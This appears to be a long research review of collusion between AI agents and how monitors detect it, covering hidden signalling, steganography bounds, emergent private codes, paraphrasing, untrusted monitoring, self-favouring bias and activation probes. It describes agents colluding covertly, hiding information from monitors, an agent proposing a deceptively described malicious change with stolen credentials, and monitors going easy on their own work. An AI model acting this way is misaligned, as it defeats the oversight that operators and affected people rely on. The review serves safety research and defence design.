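A partner can respond to a hint that a monitor lets pass because the two may need different amounts of evidence. Kaushik and colleagues describe this with two thresholds. Let E be how strongly a message, read in context, suggests a joint plan. The partner acts if E is at least θ_C, and the monitor punishes if E is at least θ_D. If θ_C is lower than θ_D, any message with

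θ_C ≤ E < θ_D

recruits the partner without bringing punishment.

They tested this idea in a game where the schemer already knew its accomplice. Each agent starts with 40 points and separately decides whether to give up 10 of them to try to take points from a victim. If both do, they split 100 points and finish with 80 each. If only one does, that agent finishes with 30. A monitor reads the schemer's message beforehand and can deduct up to 35 points from the schemer. Even after the largest deduction, a schemer that colludes successfully finishes with 45 points, more than the 40 it would have if it did nothing.

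When the schemers had to choose from ready-made messages and no monitor was present, they almost always proposed the theft openly. With a monitor present, Gemini switched to vague messages the most, whereas GPT-5.1 more often backed out. Accomplices responded to vague messages nearly as often as to direct ones, but monitors punished the vague ones less.

In 81% to 99% of cases, the monitors' written reasoning identified the vague message as an attempt to collude. When they held back, they did so because the sender could plausibly deny colluding. Unlike the clerk who takes $3,600 for a bulk order and needs more information, these monitors knew enough but wanted stronger proof. A monitor that demands less proof will punish more innocent agents.

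The models found it harder to write vague messages of their own. On the first attempt, Gemini never successfully combined an indirect proposal with an intention to take the points, while GPT-5.1 did so once in 50 trials and Claude nine times. Over 50 rounds, messages from Claude and Gemini became less direct and their scores improved, while GPT-5.1 gained little. But the schemer learned after every round exactly how many points the monitor had deducted, and a real monitor need not give such detailed feedback.

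### Offers of a secret advantage

Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, offered agents a way to collude and recorded whether they accepted. The agents played one of two four-player games, either a card game based on bluffing or a game in which players gathered apples that grew only if somebody kept a shared river clean.

The tool on offer was either a private channel to one other player or strategic hints that only the two of them would see. The standard wording described the tool as secret and unfair to the other players. An agent could refuse without penalty. If it accepted, it chose a partner, and the tool became active only if the partner also agreed.

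Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always refused. But when the offer no longer mentioned unfairness, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the channel every time and the hints 49% of the time, and Qwen accepted the channel 58% of the time and the hints 90% of the time. Four newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, also accepted a neutrally worded offer. Someone who wanted agents to collude would have no reason to describe the tool as unfair.

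The prompts strongly suggested the behaviour. They supplied the tool, explained its advantage and listed possible partners. They also told the agents to maximise their survival and points. When Zeng and Rudzicz removed that instruction, the eight models with publicly available weights behaved as before, but GPT-4.1's acceptance of the hints fell from 100% to 14%, though it still accepted the channel every time. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance fell from 100% to 24% for the hints and to 68% for the channel.

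The standard offer also came from the game's designer, which an agent could reasonably take as permission. If collusion means cooperation that the overseers have not approved, accepting that offer may not count. When the offer was not presented as coming from the designer, eight of the twelve models still accepted the channel at least 96% of the time, but GPT-4.1 accepted it only 52% of the time and the smallest Qwen model never did. An explicit ethical warning had a much larger effect, cutting acceptance to 16% or less among the larger models, though three small ones still accepted more than half the time.

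Agents willing to form an alliance often chose partners that refused. When they accepted the hints, GPT-4.1 picked Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its partner 97% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 95% of the time. Claude refused every invitation, so only 3% of GPT-4.1's offers and 5% of DeepSeek-R1's led to an alliance.

The alliances that did form were effective. Zeng and Rudzicz let four small models continue playing with the tools. In the card game, players with a private channel challenged claims 31% of the time, down from 98%, and their average score rose from about 10 points per game to 32. About three quarters of their messages included a promise not to challenge each other.

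### Agents with and without instructions to collude

These results concern agents that started with very different things:

| Agents | Reason to seek a partner | Channel | Partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026 agents | Arose from their own tasks | Improvised | Found through open requests |
| Kaushik and colleagues, chat channel | Given in the instructions | Provided | Unknown, had to be found |
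| Kaushik and colleagues, points game | Given by the rules | Provided | Known from the start |
| Zeng and Rudzicz | Winning the game | Offered | Chosen from three players |

The July agents are the best evidence that agents will cooperate without instructions from a person. But they were not entirely unprompted, because OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate, and Wijk and colleagues note that the agents may have treated requests on the board as instructions.

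The chat experiment is the best evidence that agents can find a partner discreetly. It does not show that they would try to without being told, because even the schemers who got no advice were told to identify a partner. Claude never succeeded without advice but succeeded in 60% to 90% of trials with it, which shows how much an agent's behaviour can differ from its ability.

None of these agents formed an unapproved aim without instructions and then searched discreetly for a partner. The July agents had little reason to be discreet, because asking openly worked.

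## How well can agents hide messages in ordinary text?

Some of the newest models can hide small amounts of information in ordinary-looking messages, even when another model reads each message before delivery. In an experiment from September 2026, pairs of agents running GPT-5.6 Sol learned to pass on a secret that the sender had been told not to reveal. But the secret had only four possible values, and the agents had dozens of rounds to practise.

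Steganography is hiding a message inside an ordinary-looking one so that an observer doesn't notice it. Encryption, by contrast, hides what a message says but not that it exists, so a monitor that finds an encrypted file can still flag it for investigation.

### The prisoners' problem

In 1983, Gustavus Simmons described two prisoners who want to plan an escape but can write to each other only through a warden, who reads everything. The warden will stop any letter that makes no sense, so they can't just encrypt the plan and must hide it in letters that look innocent. Two agents that want to collude while a monitor reads their messages have the same problem.

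Christian Cachin proposed a way to measure how well the prisoners are doing in 1998, and set it out more fully in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography* (Cachin, 2000). Let P_C(m) be the probability that an innocent prisoner writes the letter m, and P_S(m) the probability that a prisoner who is hiding something writes it. The relative entropy between the two is

D = Σ P_C(m) ln [P_C(m) / P_S(m)],

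where the sum runs over all possible letters. If D is zero, innocent and guilty prisoners write every letter equally often, so the warden learns nothing from reading them. The larger D is, the easier it is to tell them apart. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Cachin uses bits, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

Suppose that 50% of innocent letters and 60% of letters with hidden content end with "Thanks", and that the letters are otherwise alike. Then D is about 0.02 nats. A warden who stops every letter ending in "Thanks" catches 60% of the letters with hidden content but also stops 50% of the innocent ones, which is only slightly better than stopping letters at random.

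### How much a monitor can catch

No cleverer test would do much better. The largest possible gap between recall and false alarm rate is a quantity called the total variation distance, which Tulsiani (2025), in *Information and Coding Theory*, defines as half the sum of the differences |P_C(m) − P_S(m)|. Pinsker's inequality, which Canonne (2022) gives in its modern form, limits that distance:

recall − false alarm rate ≤ √(D / 2).

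For D = 0.02 nats, the right-hand side is √0.01, or 0.1. So no monitor, however intelligent, can have a recall more than 10 percentage points above its false alarm rate if its only information is a single message.

A monitor that must rarely accuse the innocent is in a worse position than this suggests. Cachin derives a stricter limit, which for a false alarm rate f and a recall r is

f ln(f / r) + (1 − f) ln[(1 − f) / (1 − r)] ≤ D.

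With D = 0.02 nats, the two limits work out as follows:

| False alarm rate | Highest recall under Pinsker's inequality | Highest recall under Cachin's limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 2% |
| 1% | 11% | 4.4% |
| 5% | 15% | 10.6% |
| 20% | 30% | 28.7% |

If one message in 100 has hidden content and the monitor has a false alarm rate of 1%, then out of 10,000 messages it would catch at most four of the 100 with hidden content and wrongly flag 99 others.

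A monitor has a better chance of catching a guilty sender if it can judge many of that sender's messages together. When the messages are independent, their relative entropies add up. A monitor that never raises a false alarm could catch at most 2% of guilty senders after one message, but up to 18% after ten and 86% after a hundred. To get near those limits, it would have to know how both guilty and innocent senders write, and the guilty ones would have to hide something in every message.

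How well an agent can hide a message depends on what counts as an ordinary message. Cachin points out that a string of random characters could hide a message perfectly if prisoners normally sent each other random characters, but no warden would allow that. For AI agents, nobody knows the exact probabilities of ordinary messages, which change with the task and the model. We can therefore use the limits to work out what a monitor can't do for a given D, but not how large D is for a real agent.

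### From GPT-4 to hidden reasoning

*Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2024) applied the prisoners' problem to language models. It found that the models of the time had little ability to hide messages, though GPT-4 was clearly better at it than the others. The paper recommended that developers keep testing for this ability.

According to Rose and colleagues, Mathew and colleagues showed in 2025 that hidden messages could also arise when developers reward the wrong thing. Mathew's team produced the behaviour both by training the models and by leaving them unchanged while separate models studied batches of labelled results and rewrote the agents' instructions.

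Later studies tested stronger models and looked at reasoning as well as messages. Zolkowski and colleagues asked frontier models to hide information in ordinary text, and the models could do it even when they weren't given a scheme. McCarthy and colleagues (2025) found that when developers train a model on its chain of thought as well as its answers, the model can learn to hide parts of its reasoning, and that this behavior carries over to cases outside the training.

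This result suggests that a developer who penalises bad thoughts stated as openly as those of the July 2026 agents may get fewer such statements without getting better behaviour.

A model can quickly learn to hide information when it is trained to do so. In *Auditing a Hidden-Communication Failure Mode in Hybrid Attention*, Liu trained Qwen3.6-27B to hide a single yes-or-no value in its reasoning and recover it afterwards. After 20 training steps, the model recovered the value perfectly in all ten runs. In comparison runs where the sender could not see the value, average accuracy was 55%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Because the model was trained specifically on this task and was both sender and receiver, the result is evidence about what training can teach, not about what agents learn by accident.

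### Agents that learned a private code on the job

In these experiments, people had asked the models to hide something, trained them to do it, or set up other models to improve their instructions. In *Despite Instructions*, Dineen, Ren and colleagues (2026) gave two agents a task without any of these interventions and watched whether a hidden channel developed between them.

The task was a simulated security incident. One agent, the sender, worked for a security firm, and the other, the receiver, worked for the firm's customer. In each of 60 rounds, one of four network connections was malicious, and only the sender knew which. The sender had to write a short update based on a public report that never changed, and had instructions to keep its finding confidential. The receiver then blocked one connection, and the team scored a point if that connection was malicious.

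Another instance of Sol acted as the monitor and read the report and each update before delivery. It was told to stop anything that the report did not support or that looked like a disclosure or a code. The agents had no other way to communicate. Each agent remembered the earlier rounds and learned whether the team had scored, and the sender also saw which connection the receiver had blocked.

Dineen and colleagues ran ten games with each of five models as the sender. The receiver was always Sol, and guessing would have been right 25% of the time.

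| Sender | Final choices that were correct | Final updates the monitor let through |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.8% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 96.2% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36.9% | 80% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 21.9% | 94.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8% | 10% |

Sonnet's figure is below chance because a blocked update counted as a failure. Opus established a channel in three of its ten games. Most of Luna's updates got through, but the receiver learned nothing from them.

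Sol's final updates were bland. A receiver with no memory of the earlier rounds could learn almost nothing from them and chose correctly only 26% of the time. A receiver that remembered those rounds had learned what this sender's word choices meant. When the researchers replaced an update with one the sender had written about a different connection, this receiver blocked that other connection in all 160 tests.

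The monitor approved all 320 final updates from Sol and Terra, but Dineen and colleagues later judged that 92 of them added claims that were not in the report or, in four cases, used a recognisable code. A stricter monitor could have stopped those 92, but it would have had less reason to reject the other 228. From those 228, the receiver still identified the right connection 220 times with its memory and 63 times without it.

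These agents conspired because their instructions conflicted, not for reasons of their own. They were told to maximise the team's score and to keep the finding secret, but they could reliably score only by giving the secret away. Many workplaces contain conflicts like this, but the experiment was built around one. The results also depended heavily on the set-up. In an earlier version, with a different report, monitor and form of feedback, only two of twenty Sol pairs developed a channel that met the researchers' criterion. In another early test, where the sender had explicit permission to signal, all seven pairs did.

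### What the channel needs

A simpler experiment, in which the sender chose one of four ready-made sentences instead of writing its own, helps show how the agents learned. After 24 rounds, pairs of Sol agents were right 95% of the time. Six of the nine combinations of models did better than chance. Results also depended on which model sent and which received. Sol could learn to read Sonnet's messages, but when they swapped roles, Sonnet gave the same answer on every final check.

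The receiver needed both feedback and memory to improve. Dineen and colleagues stopped a set of Sol games after eight rounds, when the receiver was right 54% of the time, and continued each game in two versions. Accuracy rose to 88% with feedback on whether the team had scored, but only to 58% without it. In a separate comparison, accuracy stayed at 25% when they erased the receiver's memory before every round.

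An overseer could therefore stop the learning by withholding results or wiping memories. But agents work less well together if they never find out whether their work succeeded, or if they keep forgetting their colleagues. Partial forgetting is not enough to stop the learning. In the security task, a receiver that remembered only the latest eight rounds was still right 96% of the time.

A monitor can do better if it sees the receiver's records. In games with Sonnet as the sender and Sol as the receiver, a simple program that used only the record of which past guesses had succeeded read 61% of the final messages correctly, compared with 65% for the receiver itself. So the code was private only because the monitor had not seen the history in which it developed. As with the supplier's $3,600, the monitor would have had to inspect more than it did to find the useful evidence.

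### What a passive observer can miss

Even a monitor with every message ever sent may lack the private records it needs. *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* (Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer who knows exactly how often an honest sender would write each message, but not which private record lies behind each one.

Suppose an assistant sends one message about each of 100 patients. Half of the patients have a certain illness, and half of the messages have an unremarkable stylistic feature. If the feature is unrelated to the illness, about 25 of the 50 ill patients will have a message with it, but if the assistant is using it to leak who is ill, all 50 will. An observer who sees only the messages counts 50 with the feature in both cases. To tell the difference, someone has to compare the messages with the patients' diagnoses, which a monitor outside the clinic normally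 isn't allowed to see.

Pandey and colleagues prove that this problem remains even if the observer also watches what the receiver does or checks that the task is being done properly. A sender can keep all these statistics unchanged and still reveal a private fact. Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help if the sender preserves the statistics of the whole series of messages.

The researchers also tested this with a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which read made-up incident records and wrote messages that sent each incident to one of 16 destinations. Each record also contained a private yes-or-no fact unrelated to the destination. The researchers modified the software around the model so that its messages revealed this fact to anyone who knew how to read them. The fact was recoverable from all 8,192 test messages. The messages still led to the right destination 98.6% of the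 time, compared with 98.9% without the modification.

Several monitors then tried to distinguish the leaking messages from honest ones. The table gives the chance that a monitor rates a leaking sample more suspicious than an honest one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The second version of the sender, designed to keep the ordinary statistics intact, still revealed the fact 97.7% of the time.

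| What the monitor has | First version | Version with ordinary statistics |
|---|---|---|
| One message and general features of the text | 0.49–0.50 | 0.49–0.50 |
| One message and knowledge of how the first version works | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| 16 messages and the same knowledge | 0.97 | 0.54 |
| 16 messages, the code and the private facts | 1.00 | 1.00 |

For the first version, the total variation distance from honest messages was about 0.19, so no monitor judging a single message could have had recall more than about 19 percentage points above its false alarm rate. Detection was much better when the monitor judged sixteen messages together, as Cachin's theory suggests it should be. At the threshold the researchers had set, the monitor caught 36 of 64 leaking groups and wrongly flagged one of 64 honest groups. One false alarm is too few to estimate the false alarm rate precisely.

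The researchers in this study wrote the leak into the software, so no agent chose to leak anything. The results therefore concern what monitors can detect, not how agents behave. They suggest that statistically normal messages give a company little assurance that its agents aren't leaking information.

Vaikuntanathan and Zamir (2026) proved that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, agents can hold hidden conversations that no practical test of the text can distinguish from honest ones. According to *Tool Use Enables Undetectable Steganography in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Rippin, Marshall and colleagues, 2026), the main difficulty for capable agents is now agreeing on a scheme for hiding messages without prior contact.

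### Rewriting the messages

Censors in the twentieth century rephrased telegrams to disrupt hidden messages. One changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased", which prompted the reply "is father dead or deceased?" An overseer of AI agents can similarly have another model paraphrase each message before delivery, which should destroy anything hidden in the choice of words.

Dineen and colleagues had a separate instance of Sol rewrite the final updates from the ten Sol games, showing it only the public report and the message. The receiver's accuracy fell from 98.8% to 45%, which is still well above the 25% expected from guessing.

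Paraphrasing was much less effective when the agents could adapt to it. In three new games, the paraphraser rewrote every update from the first round. The agents were not told that a third model was doing this. They learned more slowly than in matching games without rewriting, but by the end the receiver was right 75%, 87.5% and 87.5% of the time, compared with 100% without rewriting. Three games are very few, but Mathew and colleagues also found that hidden messages can survive paraphrasing if training has adapted them to it. Testing a paraphraser only on a channel that formed without it will overestimate its value.

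Rewriting also introduced factual errors. Of the 160 rewritten final updates, 45 described logs as under active review when they were only available or awaiting review. A customer would wrongly think that work had begun. In only 28 cases, the original kept to the report and the rewrite stated the same facts. Correct answers in those cases fell from 28 to 12, so factual errors were not the only cause of the disruption.

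Even a perfect paraphraser could not remove every hidden message, because it has to preserve the meaning, and a sender can hide information in the choice of which true thing to say. Motwani and colleagues showed that the amount of information left after ideal paraphrasing depends on how much the meaning itself can vary. An agent that may write about anything can therefore hide more information than one that may only report whether a job is finished.

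The more drastic remedy is to remove the prose. In the routing experiment, Pandey and colleagues replaced each message with just the destination that the receiver would have read from it, written in one fixed format. Recovery of the private fact fell from 100% to 49.95%, the same as guessing. On this task, the receiver made the same decisions with and without this change in all 57,344 comparisons.

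It also guarantees a limit on how much a sender can reveal, which no paraphraser in these experiments did. Once the message contains only the destination, a sender can reveal the private fact only by sending incidents to the wrong place. The fact was equally likely to be yes or no for every destination, and 1.4% of incidents went to the wrong place, so no method of reading the messages could identify the fact correctly more than 51.4% of the time, even if the sender and receiver shared a secret key. To reveal more, a sender would have to send more incidents to the wrong place, and an overseer can count those errors.

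Many jobs can't be reduced to a choice among 16 destinations. Agents that review code or negotiate a contract need to explain themselves, and they would lose most of their usefulness if limited to a form with fixed fields. But much of the traffic between agents consists of requests, approvals and status reports, which people put into forms long before AI existed.

### Hidden messages and open ones

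The agents of July 2026 hardly needed to hide their messages, since they coordinated in plain, if clipped, English. In *Emergent Price Fixing by LLM Auction Agents*, every model tested used an ordinary messaging channel to form a cartel, without any suggestion in its instructions. The agents used plain language to negotiate minimum prices and take turns at the profitable trades.

So the first step against collusion is to read what agents write. This takes few resources compared with the defences above, and it would have been enough in the largest known case. Hidden messages become important once overseers do this well, because agents may then have a reason to change how they write. Gemini often did so in the points game when a monitor was present. Reading may also stop working without anyone noticing. In one test in *Detecting Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, a model that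 read the conversation did no better than chance at recognising collusion, while detectors that examined the agents' internal activations did far better.

The hidden channels that agents have developed by themselves carry little information. A choice among four connections is two bits, and at that rate it would take 24 messages to spell out a ten-letter word. The July agents exchanged tens of thousands of posts, so they could not have organised the attack on Hugging Face that way. The receiver in the security task also knew from the start what the four options were and that a correct choice would score, so the only part of the plan it lacked was which option to choose.

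Pandey and colleagues note that even a low-capacity channel can do serious harm if agents use it for the facts that matter most. If four agents already intend to pay the same supplier and only need to know which of four to choose, two bits are enough to specify it.

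## Can one AI model be relied on to monitor another?

AI models catch a good deal of misbehaviour by other models, but there is little evidence that a capable model would report an agent whose aims it shared. After the July 2026 incident, outside investigators had to rely on a model that had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it misled them.

### Why developers leave the reading to models

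AI models are used to monitor other models mainly because there are too many transcripts for people to read. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems during tests. The company scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. At one minute each, reviewing those would take a person about 77 years of full-time work.

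A minute is also far too short to read many transcripts. According to Wijk and colleagues, those from the July incident often ran to many millions of tokens (pieces of words). At an ordinary reading speed, a person would need about a hundred hours to read two million tokens.

Speed matters too. One of the July agents allowed about 40 seconds for vetoes, so a human overseer would have had to notice the proposal, understand it and respond in that time.

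Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) distinguishes between monitoring that reviews records after an agent has acted and measures that block an action beforehand. OpenAI's reviewing model for Codex is a blocking measure. Neither kind helps with activity that never reaches it. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, roughly half of agents' tokens reached a monitor, and about 50 transcripts a week went to human reviewers.

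### A weaker model or a less trustworthy one

Developers can use a small or old model that they trust, meaning they have good reason to believe it isn't misaligned, often because it is too limited to carry out a hidden plan. But such a model may not understand what a much more capable agent is doing. A monitor as capable as the agent is more likely to understand, but developers then have the same doubts about the monitor as they have about the agent, so using one is called untrusted monitoring. Its special risk is that the monitor recognises a harmful action but doesn't report it because it shares the agent's aim.

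Suppose that a trusted monitor has a recall of 60%. A stronger, untrusted one has a recall of 90% if it is honest and 0% if it colludes. Let c be the probability that the monitor colludes when the agent is misaligned. The stronger monitor's expected recall is then

0.9 × (1 − c),

which beats 60% as long as c is below one third.

This condition can fail even though few developers think there is a one-in-three chance that their model is misaligned, because c is the chance that the monitor colludes *given that the agent is misaligned*, which can be much higher. Suppose any one model has a 2% chance of being misaligned after training. If the monitor is an unrelated model, c is at most 2% and the expected recall is at least 88%. If the monitor is another instance of the agent's own model, the two are probably misaligned together, and c could be close to 1. In that case, the monitor would report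 honestly only when the agent is harmless.

Misaligned copies won't necessarily collude, because the monitor has a different task and context, and its misalignment may not affect how it monitors. So c could be well below 1 even for copies, but developers don't know its value.

Using both monitors limits the damage. If their errors are independent, the example works out as follows:

| Monitor | Recall if the stronger model is honest | Recall if it colludes |
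|---|---|---|
| Weaker, trusted | 60% | 60% |
| Stronger, untrusted | 90% | 0% |
| Both | 96% | 60% |

The price is more false alarms, since either monitor can raise one.

Anthropic's ratings in its *Risk Report* show a similar difference. The company considers its safeguards "likely" to mitigate catastrophic harm from misalignment that it knows about or that appears only in some contexts, but only "somewhat likely" to do so for unknown misalignment that pervades a model. One would expect this difference if Claude models do much of the monitoring, because misalignment of that kind could affect the monitor too.

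### An analyst that had taken part

Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI to study about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million entries from the message board, most of them fragments of files. They gave most of the work to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, many of which managed large teams of other agents. OpenAI raised the agents' text-processing limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages.

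The investigators were also asking Sol to judge the actions of its own copies, which produced 122 of the 1,196 transcripts in the largest batch.

The investigators tried to check the analysts' work by hand, but short extracts made little sense without a lot of context. The analysts' reports were long and hard to follow, and often did not highlight the most important findings, so the investigators had to defer to the analysts to a substantial extent.

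Some of the errors the investigators caught were plain mistakes. One analyst missed a large amount of data while preparing a figure, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators also asked an analyst to look through all the transcripts for anything interesting. Many of its claims did not hold up when checked, though it did find some real conflicts between agents.

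Other errors favoured the agents under review, because Sol tended to adopt their viewpoint. One agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository, with a description that made the change look innocent. The analyst's write-up did not make clear that this behaviour was malicious and deceptive. Wijk and colleagues also worry that the analysts exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the agents were, which would not have favoured the agents.

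The investigators never caught Sol lying, but they write that they cannot rule it out and are not confident they would have noticed. They were concerned partly because Sol had taken part in the attack, and partly because reading many transcripts of agents helping one another might have made the analysts more inclined to side with the agents.

This doubt affects some findings much more than others. OpenAI's and Hugging Face's own records confirm that the attack happened, and the investigators could trace messages to the actions that produced them. The finding that agents gave little thought to deceiving people is less secure, because it rests on three searches in which Sol looked for deception and judged what counted. When one agent's reasoning included the word "suspicious", for instance, an analyst dismissed the case, judging that the agent was worried about an automated service and not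 a person. That may well be right, but a biased analyst could get such a judgment wrong on purpose.

Wijk and colleagues believe that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' errors. They also say that without AI, the investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time they had. They could have had another company's model reread a sample of the transcripts and compared its accounts with Sol's, though OpenAI might not have wanted to send its models' chains of thought to a competitor.

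### METR's review of Anthropic

In its risk report covering the period to 15 July 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot, had already assessed the risk from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In October, METR published a review of Anthropic's new estimate.

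In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) give as their best guess that the risk was indeed low, but they attribute this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, not to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They call the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubt that its methods would detect a higher risk.

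They also concluded that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They based this on examples that Anthropic left out of the public version of its report. Outsiders can't check those examples, but Anthropic had no obvious reason to make its monitoring look worse to a reviewer than it was.

The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they did not test the monitors. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage, but the reviewers state that it removed nothing and that their conclusions did not change.

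If the risk is low mainly because the models' capabilities are limited, that reassurance will disappear as models improve. Developers trust weak monitors for the same reason, and it will no longer apply once the monitors are more capable. Anthropic's report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, but a sceptic could hardly accept that review as independent, since the assessment is supposed to establish whether Claude can be trusted.

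### Do models go easy on themselves?

A monitor might be lenient toward copies of itself without any plan to help them. Comparing how often it flags different models is a poor test of this, because the models also differ in what they write. In the experiment by Dineen and colleagues, a Sol monitor passed every final update from Sol but only 10% of those from Claude Sonnet 5. Favouritism could explain this gap, but Sonnet's updates may also have given the monitor more reason to object.

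Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, avoid the problem by keeping the action the same and changing only how they present it. In the baseline, the action appears in a new conversation as something a user has submitted, and the model rates it. In the other versions, the action appears as the model's own earlier output, and the model rates it either in the same response or when the user asks afterwards. Khullar and colleagues tested ten models on tasks that included fixing software, handling email and responding to possible scams.

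The models judged the same work more favourably when it appeared to be their own. In the software task, each model rated whether a proposed fix was correct, and tests of the code showed whether it was. The results below give the chance that a working fix received a higher rating than a faulty one:

| How the model saw the fix | Chance of ranking the pair correctly |
|---|---|
| In a fresh conversation | 0.99 |
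| In a follow-up question after writing it | 0.92 |
| In the same response in which it wrote it | 0.89 |

The models therefore ranked the wrong fix first in about 8% to 11% of pairs instead of 1%. Most of the change came from higher ratings for faulty code, while ratings for correct code rose less. In a setting where the models had written insecure code after reading misleading comments, they were five times as likely to approve that code when it was presented as their own work.

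Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of disclosing a confidential document as 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation, but as 0 when the disclosure was its own. Large changes in the opposite direction were five to ten times less common. Giving models more room to reason did not consistently help.

The bias came from the action's place in the model's own conversation, and was strongest when the model really had produced the action. Simply telling a model that it had written the action had little effect. Developers who use one instance to monitor another should therefore avoid most of the bias if the monitor reads the action in a fresh conversation. An agent that approves its own work at the end of a job will still be biased.

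Developers often test monitors on a fixed set of examples written by people or other models. Khullar and colleagues found the bias much weaker or absent on such examples, so these tests could overstate how well a monitor performs when it checks its own output.

There is also some evidence of leniency toward related models. Khullar and colleagues cite 2025 work by Spiliopoulou and colleagues in which models preferred the output of models from the same family. But those answers may have been better, and preferring one answer to another doesn't show that a model would excuse a harmful act.

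### Error, leniency or collusion

When a monitor misses something, the first question is whether it had the evidence. The Next Web reports that the filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on about 133 million contractor chats over eleven months. The monitor's motives can't explain that failure, because it never checked those chats.

Anthropic had a similar problem when it looked for break-ins by its models. AI agents carried out the first search, which covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. The search missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access, and the company discovered them only in August while collecting material for METR. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. Nothing suggests that Claude saw this incident and withheld it.

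In the wider search of 481 million transcripts, Claude found all four incidents again and no others as serious, so it does sometimes report other instances of Claude. But four incidents is a small sample. Even if they were typical, a monitor that catches only 47% of such incidents would find all four about 5% of the time. And they were not typical, since all four came from tests built by the same outside partner.

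If the monitor did have the evidence, its chain of thought may show whether it understood that evidence. In the points game run by Kaushik and colleagues, monitors usually recognised a vague proposal to collude but required stronger proof before punishing it. The monitors' decisions alone would not distinguish this caution from loyalty to the schemer.

Ordinary errors, leniency and collusion should still produce different patterns. An unreliable monitor will miss hard cases no matter which agent is responsible, and will also make mistakes that help nobody, as Sol did when it invented differences between datasets. The leniency that Khullar and colleagues found should mostly disappear in a fresh conversation. A colluding monitor would flag a harmful action by an outsider but let the same action through from an agent it took for an ally, especially when its silence would serve their shared aim.

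Developers can look for this pattern by showing a monitor transcripts that are identical except for which agent appears to have acted and what its goal was. They would need about 200 transcripts in each version to have a good chance of detecting a fall in recall from 90% to 80%. A clear fall would be strong evidence against the monitor, but finding no fall would be weaker evidence in its favour, because a colluding monitor might recognise the test and report everything. Probes, which examine a model's internal activations, could help because they do not depend on what the monitor reports.

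The July transcripts would allow a rougher version of this test. Sol's analysts could rate the 122 transcripts from Sol and a matched group from the internal research model, while human readers rate a sample of both. If the analysts were more lenient than the human readers toward Sol but not toward the other model, that would suggest partiality toward copies. If they were just as lenient toward the other model, Sol might be adopting the viewpoint of whatever it reads, or siding with AI agents in general. Having Sol rate the records of a human intruder who had done the same things would help distinguish between these two explanations.

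## Can monitors detect collusion from inside the models?

In some tests, monitors that examine the inner workings of AI models detect almost perfectly when agents have been told to collude. They are much worse at identifying which of those agents decided to collude. Rose and colleagues developed a method that examines a whole group of agents at once, but Mohsin and Rahman (2026) argue in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* that such results look better than they are.

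An agent can keep a plan out of its messages and its chain of thought, but the model still has to process the plan to act on it.

### Activations and probes

A language model splits text into tokens and passes each one through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for each token, called activations, which the next layer uses as input. Qwen3-32B, for example, has 64 layers and 5,120 activations per token at each layer. A token's activations depend on everything in the context up to that token, including private instructions that a reader of the agent's messages never sees.

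A linear probe is a weighted sum of these numbers. To build one, researchers record activations from agents they know to be honest or dishonest, then use logistic regression, a standard statistical method, to find the weights that best separate the two groups. The weights define a direction, and the probe measures how far an agent's activations lie along it.

### From a score for each agent to a score for the group

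Rose and colleagues record each agent's activations at the last token of its public responses, in five layers near the middle of the model. They rescale every activation to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The score of agent j is then

s_j = z_j · d = Σ z_jk d_k,

where z_j is the agent's list of rescaled activations, d is the learned direction, scaled to length 1, and the sum runs over all the activations k. With only two activations and d = (0.6, 0.8), an agent at (2, 1) scores 2.0 and an agent at (−1, 0.5) scores −0.2. A higher score means that the agent looks more like the colluders in the training data.

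The next step is to combine the agents' scores, or their full activations, into one number for the group. The monitor treats the group as honest unless this number passes a threshold that honest groups rarely reach.

Rose and colleagues tried five ways of combining the evidence:

| Name | What it measures | When it should work best |
|---|---|---|
| Peak Suspicion | The highest score in the group | At least one colluder stands out |
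| Deception Split | Average of the top two scores minus the average of the rest | Two colluders stand apart from an honest majority or half |
| Asymmetry Probe | Variance, range, average and split of the scores, weighed together | The scores are unevenly spread, but no agent stands out |
| Sorted Concatenation | All agents' activations, joined in order of score | Collusion affects much of the group |
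| Activation Alignment | Average similarity between pairs of agents' activations | Agents are exchanging hidden signals |

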